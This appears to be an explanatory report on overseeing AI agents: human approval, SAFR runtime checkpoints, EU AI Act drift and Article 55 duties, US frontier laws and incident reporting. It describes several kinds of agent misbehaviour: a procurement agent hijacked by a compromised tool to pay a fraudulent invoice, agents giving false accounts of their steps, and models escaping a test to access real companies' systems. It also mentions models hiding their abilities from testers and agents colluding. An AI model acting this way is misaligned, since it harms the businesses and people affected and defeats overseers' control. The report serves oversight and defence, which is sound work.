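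People who approve agents' actions can become careless, especially when almost every request is harmless. IMDA recommends tracking how long people take to decide and how often they reject or modify an agent's proposed action (the override rate). Very quick decisions or a low override rate may mean that people are approving actions without reading them. IMDA also suggests looking for individuals whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

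Organisations should interpret these figures cautiously. In the base-rate example, a perfect reviewer would override fewer than 1% of flagged calls, so a low override rate is what good reviewing would produce. A high rate might mean that the reviewer is vigilant or that the agent performs badly. A fairer test is to insert simulated harmful requests among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches. The software must ensure that a test request has no effect if approved.

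IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear, since a long log is difficult to assess quickly. The reviewer may need to edit a complex plan, and the organisation can require a written reason for a high-risk action. CodeBuddy translates complicated commands into plain language and mentions any side effects, so an engineer can see, for example, that a command will back up a database without changing it, though the explanation is only useful if it is accurate.

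Reviewers also need to know the subject. X0PA trains recruiters to recognise cases its agents may handle badly, such as candidates with unusual career paths or little past data. An untrained reviewer might accept an applicant's low score without questioning it.

### Reviewing performance over time

Gradual changes are hard to see from individual alerts, so IMDA also recommends regular audits and continued testing after deployment. Even then, small changes can take a long time to detect. Suppose an agent's error rate rises from an established 2% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a standard statistical test, an auditor would need to check about 1,750 randomly chosen decisions. At 50 a week, that would take 35 weeks, and the agent would be making 50% more errors than before throughout that time.

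Automated comparisons can be quicker. A provider could run the same 500 test applications through the recruitment agent every week and check whether the rankings change. This would reveal changes in the agent but not changes in its rankings caused by new kinds of applicants, so the provider would still need to examine live results.

IMDA suggests using monitoring results to improve training data and tests. X0PA lets recruiters override its system's recommendations and uses their feedback to refine the system. Such feedback can correct mistakes, but it can also introduce recruiters' prejudices into the system. The organisation should therefore review changes prompted by monitoring as it would any other change.

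### How GovTech introduced coding assistants

A gradual rollout gives an organisation time to learn how to monitor an agent before an error can affect many people. GovTech introduced the coding assistants Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025, and Claude Code in April 2026. It first tested them for common failures and attacks and added technical controls.

In the first phase, GovTech restricted three things:

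- Users: only its own employees, whom it could train more easily than developers across the whole government
- Tools: only the assistants' built-in abilities, with no connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP)
- Systems: only those that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access.

Meanwhile, it set up central logging and monitoring and tried out a way for developers to connect to approved MCP servers from a sandbox. It also ran simulated attacks to test these safeguards.

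The second phase was beginning when IMDA described the project in 2026. GovTech planned to extend the assistants to developers in other agencies, and then to vendors and contractors. It would add outside tools separately, starting with the design software Figma, and offer them to its own developers first. This is good practice because adding new users and new tools at the same time would make it harder to tell which had caused a problem.

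GovTech also changed safeguards that developers found burdensome. It let developers run the assistants in sandboxes built into the operating system, where the assistants could run some commands without constantly asking for approval, and it stopped requiring complex containers on developers' own computers. These changes probably improved security as well as convenience, since people tend to work around controls that slow them down. But IMDA's account includes no figures on incidents, blocked actions or code quality, so it shows how to organise a rollout but not how much harm the phases prevented.

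### Checking each action before it happens

On 3 July 2026, Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, and a group of companies published a paper proposing Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which are meant to stop harmful actions before they take effect. The eight companies were Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*.

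SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the agent's proposal travels in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The proposal then passes through four components:

1. Agent identity: the system checks that the proposal comes from a registered agent.
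2. Controls repository: it retrieves the relevant rules, which may come from law, company policy, the product or the user's own instructions.
3. Disposition engine: it compares the proposal with those rules and chooses an outcome.
4. Audit log: it records the decision in a tamper-evident log to which software can only add entries.

The engine has four possible outcomes, shown here with examples for an agent that pays a company's suppliers.

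| Outcome | Effect | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | A regular monthly invoice for the usual amount |
| Observe | The action goes ahead, and the system flags it for monitoring | An unusually large but permitted payment to a regular supplier |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person | The first payment to a supplier's new bank account |
| Deny | The system refuses the action | A payment from an account the agent has no authority to use |

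In *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, Boksic (2026) says that how much oversight an action needs depends on its reversibility, the money involved, the potential harm to customers, its regulatory sensitivity and how unusual it is. These factors resemble those IMDA recommends for a risk assessment before launch, but SAFR applies them to each action. A bank can therefore let an agent pay small invoices alone but require approval for large ones.

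Such a checkpoint could have stopped the attack on the procurement agent described earlier, in which a compromised tool instructed the agent to change a supplier's bank account and pay it. A rule that escalates payments to recently changed accounts would have sent the €48,000 payment to a person for review. That person would still have to notice the fraud, and the envelope might not help. According to Boksic, the paper warns that a sophisticated attack could produce a false but internally consistent account of the agent's steps. He recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's requests. Boksic was writing for Treblle, which sells software for making such records, but the advice is sound because an agent's account of its own actions is unreliable when an attacker is influencing it.

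Institutions can adapt their agents to produce the envelope, or use a gateway that intercepts requests from existing agents, according to Fintech News Singapore. A gateway is probably easier to add to a supplier's agent, but it captures only what passes through it, which may include a payment request but not the agent's reason for making it.

Companies including Mastercard, Visa and Manulife have contributed examples of SAFR's use in areas such as payments and client engagement. SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not indicate future ones. MAS will still expect a bank that ignores SAFR to meet the separate AI risk guidelines.

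A bank's checkpoint also works poorly if the bank cannot tell an agent from a customer. When a customer gives an agent her password, the bank may see an ordinary login and have no record of what she authorised the agent to do. In November, MAS's chief, Chia Der Jiun, warned people not to share their login details with agents. MAS will develop a common "know your agent" protocol for exchanging trusted information between customers' agents and financial institutions (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*). Until banks adopt such a protocol, their monitoring will cover their own agents much better than their customers' agents.

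### Deciding which changes need a new review

Small changes can have large effects when several agents depend on one another. IMDA advises organisations to define in advance what will trigger a review:

- technical changes, such as a new model or a modified tool
- changes in the environment, such as a move into a new field or a different business context
- performance problems, such as anomalies or worse results
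- changes in legal requirements.

Riskier changes to an agent should get a deeper review. In IMDA's examples, refining a prompt may need only a light review, while updating the model or adjusting the agent's autonomy may need a full governance review. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

A prompt change that takes seconds to make can have serious effects. For example, adding the sentence "reject anyone with a gap in their career" to a recruitment agent's instructions could exclude many parents and people who have been ill. Organisations would be safer judging a change by its effect in tests than by how much text or code it alters.

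EU law applies a narrower test, which is whether the change is a substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), a change made after release qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment. The provider of a recruitment agent carries out this assessment itself, so the main burdens are testing, documentation and delay.

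The table applies both approaches to the same agent. The EU column gives the likely answer, which would depend on the details.

| Change | Level of review in Singapore | Substantial modification in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions ask for shorter summaries, and tests show no effect on rankings | Light | No |
| The provider switches to a new model within limits it planned and documented | Full | No |
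| The model's developer changes the model unexpectedly, and accuracy falls below the documented level | Full | Probably |
| The agent may now reject applicants without a recruiter's approval | New risk assessment | Probably, unless the provider had planned it |
| The employer starts using the agent to evaluate existing staff | New risk assessment | Yes, if the provider assessed it only for recruitment, and the employer may become the provider |

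A planned change can therefore need a full internal review in Singapore but no new conformity assessment in the EU, where the provider would still have to update its documentation and keep monitoring the agent. The EU test also does not cover every change that matters. If the labour market shifts and the agent starts to perform badly, the provider must deal with the new risk under Articles 9 and 72, even though nobody has changed the system.

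### Can an agent that drifts comply with the EU Act?

Behavioural drift is a change in how an agent acts over time without a deliberate redesign. It can occur as the agent builds up memories, adjusts to feedback or receives different information from its tools. This makes it hard to cover in a process that reviews one change at a time. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

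The Act requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, at an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. If an unplanned change affects the system's compliance, the provider must assess it again. A provider that cannot trace how its agent's behaviour has changed cannot tell whether such a change has occurred, so it cannot show that the agent its customers are using still meets the requirements that the original version met.

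Drift probably can count as a change to the "system" under the Act, even when only the contents of the memory grow and the model and code remain the same. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. This exception would hardly be necessary if learned changes could never be substantial modifications. It is less clear whether storing notes in a memory is "learning" in this sense, but Nannini and colleagues include the accumulation of memory in the Act's concept of adaptiveness.

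An agent's adaptation falls under the exception for planned changes if the technical documentation limits what the agent may remember and how far its accuracy may vary, and the agent stays within those limits. The provider must be able to show that it has done so, which requires tracing the agent's drift. A statement that "the agent may adapt to its users" would permit almost anything and would be unlikely to satisfy an authority.

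Version pinning removes another source of drift by preventing a model's developer from suddenly changing the agent's behaviour. The provider fixes the exact version of the model, instructions and tools, and changes them only after a review. The agent's memory can still grow, and a remote tool can still return different results. Pinning is also temporary, because developers retire old models. Pinned software may miss security fixes, so the provider needs a quick way to test and approve urgent updates.

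Runtime policy checks such as SAFR's limit the consequences of drift, whatever its cause. If a payment agent gradually becomes more likely to pay doubtful invoices, the checkpoint will still enforce its spending limit. However, these checks may not detect drift within permitted actions. A recruitment agent is allowed to rank applicants, so a check on each ranking could pass every ranking while the agent slowly began to place disabled applicants lower. Detecting this drift requires comparing results over time.

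The conclusion is less sweeping when a provider combines these measures. A provider could pin the model and tools, save dated copies of the memory, enforce limits on the agent's actions and regularly rerun fixed tests. It would then know a good deal about when and how the agent's behaviour had changed, and could restore an earlier version.

How many agents could meet the standard depends on what "untraceable" means. Many could if a provider must only detect changes in behaviour and judge whether they affect compliance, but very few agents built on language models could if the provider must also explain why the model's behaviour changed. The first reading fits the Act better, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification refers to a change's effect on compliance and purpose and doesn't require a full explanation of its cause. But Nannini and colleagues noted in April 2026 that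 the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on behavioural change at runtime, so a provider could not be sure that authorities would agree.

The hardest case is an agent that learns separately at each customer. A provider with 200 customers may have 200 versions of the recruitment agent's memory, some of which it cannot see. Tests on the provider's own copy would not show how the others behave. The provider could ask deployers to run the tests, keep each memory small enough to inspect, or clear the memory after every vacancy. Clearing the memory would make the agent somewhat less helpful to recruiters, but would bring it much closer to the version the provider assessed.

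## What developers of the most capable models must assess and disclose

A company that builds a recruitment agent can pin the model version and rerun its tests every week, but it usually cannot inspect the model's internals. The model's developer can read its unedited reasoning, remove its safeguards to see what it would do without them, and retrain it if the results are bad. Thousands of agents may also use the same model, so a single weakness in it can affect all of them.

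For these reasons, the EU and three US states place separate duties on the developers of the most capable models, regardless of what their customers build. The main drawback is that a developer does not know which tools and permissions each customer will give its agent.

### Article 55 and the models it covers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. This means a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on the model. The model's provider must:

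- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track, document and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber attacks.

These duties are already enforceable, unlike the high-risk rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways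 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

Most models enter this category by exceeding the training threshold described earlier. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission says a model's tool use or autonomy can be decisive. A model below the threshold could therefore qualify if it can carry out long tasks alone.

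These criteria are hard to apply because autonomy and tool use depend partly on the agent built around the model. A developer might release a model with no tools, and a customer might connect it to 50 the following week. Annex XIII refers to the tools a model has access to but does not specify whether tools added by customers count. The most sensible reading would include tools the developer can reasonably foresee.

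The training threshold may also cover too many models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice say they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, and urge the Commission to update the threshold.

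### How the Code of Practice assesses a model

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories of the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list. Developers that don't sign must still meet Article 55 and demonstrate their compliance some other way.

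In the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out four steps for a developer to complete before release:

1. Identify the systemic risks. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The developer must also consider others, such as risks to fundamental rights.
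2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria set in advance and a safety margin.
4. If they are not, add safeguards or restrict or withhold the model, and then repeat the assessment.

The chapter covers models, not complete agents, but it refers to autonomy, tools and agents at several points.

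| Stage | What the Code includes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Abilities to work autonomously, plan far ahead, use tools and evade oversight; tendencies to collude or conflict with other AI systems | Two purchasing agents built on the same model secretly coordinate their bids |
| Testing | Tools and supporting software that match the model's expected use | Testers give the model a browser and a command line |
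| Safeguards | Ways to make groups of agents safer, such as model identification and special communication protocols | A website can recognise which model is behind an agent |
| Monitoring | The developer's own products that use the model | The developer monitors the model inside its coding agent |
| Reassessment | New tools, or major changes in how other systems use the model | The developer repeats its assessment before adding computer use |

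The testing requirement probably matters most for agents, because testers may learn little about what a model could do with a browser if it only answers questions. Testers must also match the skills of likely attackers and reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities. The Code includes safeguards for groups of agents only as an example, so a developer can leave them out if its other measures are adequate.

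The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days to assess most risks. That may be too little time to find problems that appear only after an agent has built up months of memory, though testers could give the model an artificial memory.

Developers must also use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or they have searched for evaluators and cannot find any. This is a stronger check than Article 9 provides for a recruitment agent, whose provider can do all the testing itself.

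### Monitoring the model and keeping records

After release, signatories must gather information on the model's abilities, behaviour and effects. Samwald and colleagues suggest collecting users' feedback, paying people to find flaws, searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

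Developers still have an incomplete view of customers' agents. A developer may see its model request a payment, but not whether the money reached the right supplier. If customers download the model and run it themselves, the developer may see nothing. It therefore depends on customers to report failures. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

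The developer must give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, although the office may allow a short delay. The report must justify the decision to release the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Developers must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. If a developer makes a deliberate change that undermines its case for the model's safety, it must reassess the model and update the report before releasing the change.

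Signatories keep documentation on the model's design, integration into other systems, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and records of serious incidents for at least five. Neither requirement obliges them to keep a full trace of what each customer's agent did. An investigator in 2035 might therefore learn how a developer tested its model in 2026, but not why an agent using that model rejected a particular applicant.

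### Does Article 55 apply when an agent escapes a test?

In September 2026, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the EU could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December.

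Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that it never intended to test in the real world. The Commission could respond that the agent acted on real companies' systems, and that Article 55 requires developers to manage risks throughout a model's life.

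The Commission's position is stronger if the developer had already released the model, because the exclusion covers only activity before release. Signatories to the Code agree to assess risks during development, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 addresses developers' internal use of models more directly. Large frontier developers must publish and annually update a framework explaining how they identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set.

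The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The model would have to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, as a California State Assembly committee analysis explains, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
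- carries out a cyber attack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The second and third of these describe things an agent could do, although the law doesn't use the word.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified model, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must also include the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with the EU's approach, in which developers report directly to regulators. The EU Code calls for public summaries only where they are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

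California's approach gives the public more information about released models, but not about internal use. The state exempts the summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services from its public records law, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* digest. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

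The law protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Without such reports, outsiders may have no way to learn that a developer's internal agents are evading controls.

### New York's law and Illinois's audits

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses much the same definitions, thresholds and structure as the other two state laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports.

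Illinois's Senate Bill 315 adds an annual independent audit for large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond California and New York. An MS Law Group analysis written before the governor signed the bill says auditors would check whether the developer follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The law also sets rules on auditors' access to information and on retaining and publishing audit results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

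An audit of this kind mainly tests whether a developer keeps its own promises. A developer that promises to "consider" the risks of tool use can pass more easily than one that promises to test every new tool before release. Auditors could report a vague promise as a gap, but the law would be more demanding if it set minimum tests.

The transparency reports contain little that would help a company choose a model for its agent. Illinois requires them to include general details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer can comply without disclosing how often its model calls the wrong tool or follows instructions hidden in a CV.

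| Framework | Legal force | Outside check | Who receives the information | Record-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet Article 55, which is binding | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions | AI Office; public summaries where necessary | Model documentation for 10 years, incident records for 5 |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Disclosure of any outside evaluation, but no required audit | Public; confidential summaries of internal-use risk go to the state | Redacted information for 5 years |
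| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No required annual audit | Public and state regulators | Framework and transparency reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027 | Annual audit from 2028 | Public and state regulators | Framework, transparency reports and audit results |

### The voluntary federal layer

The US federal government formally relies on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, an executive order called for a framework for government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Developers may therefore not feel free to refuse a request for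 access.

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. In December, the companies agreed to the following deadlines, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| What each company has agreed to do | Due |
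|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Have independent board members check compliance (a target, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

The accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Meta and Nvidia have not signed the EU Code, while Amazon and Microsoft have signed the Code but not the accord.

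The deadlines bring in outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. It is also doubtful that these audits will satisfy Illinois. The state can accept compliance with federal laws, regulations or guidance that impose equivalent or stricter requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. However, a voluntary promise to hire an auditor does not obviously impose any requirement.

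### The gap between model rules and agent rules

An ordinary business error can fall outside both the rules for frontier models and those for high-risk agents. For three possible failures, the table shows whether each set of rules would require a company to assess the risk.

| Failure | EU rules for models with systemic risk | State frontier laws | EU rules for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
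| An accounting agent pays a fraudulent €48,000 invoice | No | No | No |
| A recruitment agent ranks disabled applicants lower | Only if the bias amounts to a systemic risk | No | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Agents attack hospitals' computers, and more than 50 patients die | Yes | Yes | Only if the agents themselves are high-risk |

The invoice payment may still breach a contract or a bank's rules, and discrimination law can protect the applicants. But none of these would necessarily require the model's developer to look for the weakness before release.

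The recruitment case is less clear under the EU's rules. The Code includes discrimination among the risks developers should consider, and bias in one model could affect applicants at thousands of companies. However, a systemic risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much simpler software can discriminate too.

### Should these laws focus on catastrophic harm?

One reason for this focus is that a mass poisoning cannot be undone, whereas a company can recover some mistaken payments, claim on its insurance or stop using the agent. Another is that customers have good reason to prevent errors that cost them money, but a developer might underinvest in preventing a disaster that would mostly harm strangers.

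Narrowly focused requirements are also easier to enforce. A regulator can examine a few developers closely but could not check how their models behave in every customer's business. Developers cannot check this either, because an error may result from the customer's instructions or data. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, argue that where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment.

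The same report finds that misuse, unreliable information and failures in critical systems already cause harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. This is a reason not to focus on catastrophes alone, because a law that concentrates on them may direct the most careful testing to the risks with the least evidence.

Many small errors can also add up to a large loss. Suppose agents built on one model take 100 million actions a day, one action in 10,000 is wrong, and each error costs $300:

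*100,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10,000 errors a day*

*10,000 errors × $300 × 365 days ≈ $1.1 billion a year*

The annual loss exceeds California's $1 billion figure, but it would not count as a catastrophe because it does not come from a single incident.

Small failures can also give early warning of large ones. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction to pay the wrong supplier has the same weakness as one that obeys a hidden instruction to shut down a power station. A developer that studies only failures as serious as the shutdown would miss much of the available evidence. The EU Code partly reflects this by treating near misses as a possible reason to reassess a model.

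The narrow focus is justified for duties that can delay or block a release, because extending them to every business error would be unworkable. The case for it is much weaker for disclosure. Developers that already test their models with tools could publish how often the models follow hidden instructions, exceed their permissions or call the wrong tool. Customers would still need to test their own agents, since the rates depend on each agent's design, but the published rates would help them choose a model and decide which actions need a person's approval.

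## Handling and reporting incidents

When an agent causes harm, the organisation that runs it has to detect the problem, stop the agent, preserve the evidence, find the cause, notify the right people and correct the fault. These steps overlap because some legal deadlines expire before the organisation can find the cause.

### Why stopping an agent does not undo its actions

In the procurement attack described earlier, a compromised tool led the agent to replace a supplier's bank details at 10:42:03 and pay €48,000 four seconds later. If a live alert let the company stop the agent at 10:45, the attacker would still have the money, and the contract database would still contain the attacker's account number. A legitimate payment to the same supplier that afternoon would also go to the attacker.

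Each kind of action needs its own repair:

| What the agent did | What remains after it stops | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a database record | The wrong record, which other software may use | Restore the old value and check what relied on the new one |
| Made a payment | The loss | Ask the bank to recall the money, which may fail |
| Sent an email | The recipient's copy | Send a correction |
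| Started another agent or a scheduled task | A process that may still be running | Find it, end it and withdraw its credentials |
| Wrote a false note to shared memory | Other agents that read the note | Delete the note and review decisions based on it |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend that organisations prepare for this with containment mechanisms that limit how far a failure can spread, rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and response procedures that staff have tested. They also recommend rollback, which returns an agent to an earlier version known to behave well. Rollback does not reverse the effects of the agent's earlier actions, so the company would still have to recover the €48,000 itself.

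The six agencies suggest letting the agent keep some of its functions, a less drastic option than the shutdown and fallback in Singapore's framework. For example, a customer service agent could lose its ability to issue refunds but continue to answer questions. This works if the fault affects only refunds, but an agent under an attacker's influence might also give customers false answers.

Revoking the agent's credentials at the systems it uses is usually a sensible first step. This also stops any sub-agents that share those credentials, and it works even if the agent ignores a command to stop. Staff can then use the trace to list what the agent changed and repair the most urgent items first. In the procurement case, they would block payments to the altered account before correcting the database.

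### Preserving the evidence

Repairs can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Rolling back the procurement agent might overwrite its memory, and updating the exchange-rate tool might remove the version that contained the malicious instructions.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident involving a high-risk system must not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists software updates, configuration changes, log file edits and data overwriting among the alterations to consider.

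This rule is harder to follow with an agent because each new task may also alter the agent, by adding to its memory or pushing older material out. The provider should pause the agent quickly and copy its memory, instructions, model version, permissions and list of running sub-agents before changing anything. Blocking its credentials from outside stops the harm and leaves the agent largely intact.

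### Finding a cause spread over several agents

When planning, retrieval and execution agents jointly approve a wrong payment, as in the six agencies' earlier example, investigators may not find a single agent at fault, because each may have done its own small job correctly.

The agencies recommend investigating such incidents with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a companion to the hazard analysis method they suggest for use before deployment. CAST comes from safety engineering and treats an accident as a failure of the controls that should have prevented it. Applied to the payment, it would involve these steps:

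1. Define the loss and the rule that should have prevented it, such as "pay only invoices that match a current contract".
2. Draw the control structure, including the three agents, the payment system, the finance staff and the managers who set their targets.
3. Establish what each part was responsible for, what information it had, and why it acted as it did.
4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as missing feedback or changes that nobody reviewed.
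5. Recommend changes to the controls.

The investigators might find that the retrieval agent supplied an expired contract and that the execution agent checked only that a contract existed. The finance team might have stopped reviewing small payments after a staff cut. Replacing the retrieval agent would leave the other two weaknesses in place.

CAST complements the step-scoring methods discussed earlier, which estimate how much each step influenced the result. An investigator could use a score to find the expired contract and CAST to explain why nothing caught it. CAST takes time and skilled staff, and two teams may draw the control structure differently. It also does not identify a single cause, which is awkward for a company that must tell a regulator whether its product caused the harm.

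### What the EU counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights
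- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 contains the duty to report these incidents. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its start date as 2 August 2026, but the duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have no practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027.

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on the duty. The Commission published a draft for consultation on 26 September 2025, and no final version appears to have followed. Companies can use the draft to see what the Commission is thinking, but it may change.

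The draft guidance would require providers to report breaches of fundamental rights only when they interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, such as when a credit scoring system excludes people with names from a certain region. The Commission wants to avoid flooding authorities with minor cases. But the words "serious" and "large scale" do not appear in the fundamental rights part of the Act's definition, so a court could find that the Act requires more reports than the draft does. A provider that discovers discrimination against a few people would be safer reporting it.

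The draft's test for property is whether the damage prevents the property from serving its purpose. The cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but this threshold is not decisive. The test suits machines much better than money, and it is unclear how it would apply to a fraudulent payment.

### When an agent causes harm through another system

Suppose an ambulance service uses an agent to dispatch ambulances, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. The agent wrongly marks a road as closed in the city's traffic system. A separate navigation system then sends an ambulance on a longer route, and the patient suffers permanent injury.

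Under the draft, the agent's error counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred as it did without the error. The error need only be a likely cause, and it can be an indirect one. The provider would have to report the injury if the patient would probably have avoided it had the traffic system still shown the road as open, even though another company's software chose the route. The draft's examples mostly involve a person between the error and the harm, such as a doctor who relies on a faulty image analysis, but the same reasoning applies equally to a chain of software.

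The draft excludes incidents that result from users' wrong and unexpected use of a system, or from their unexpected errors. This exclusion could cover an incident caused by a dispatcher who deliberately entered false closures. It would apply less convincingly if an outsider hid instructions in a document the agent read, because the outsider is not a user. Hidden instructions are also a well-known danger that a provider should expect.

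The test can miss causes when two agents make the same mistake. If the ambulance agent and a roadworks agent both wrongly marked the road as closed, correcting only one error would not have prevented the injury. Read literally, the test would therefore treat neither agent as a cause. Authorities would do better to ask whether the injury would have occurred if neither agent had made the error, and to expect a report from each provider whose system is high-risk.

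### Who reports to whom, and when the clock starts

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the EU country where the incident occurred. If it doesn't know the location, the draft tells it to use the deployer's place of business. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. These are the outer limits, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident:

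- 15 days for most serious incidents
- 10 days for a death
- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement, which is broadly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests across several member states.

A provider that establishes the link on the third day therefore can't wait until the fifteenth to report. If it lacks some of the facts, it can submit an incomplete report first. The draft suggests doing so when nobody can tell within two days whether a disruption will prove irreversible.

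A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. A small ambulance service could then have to investigate an agent whose inner workings it cannot see, which is another reason to name an emergency contact in the contract.

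Under Article 73, the 15-day reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The draft mentions only the provider in one paragraph and both in another. A cautious provider would assume that the period can start when the deployer becomes aware.

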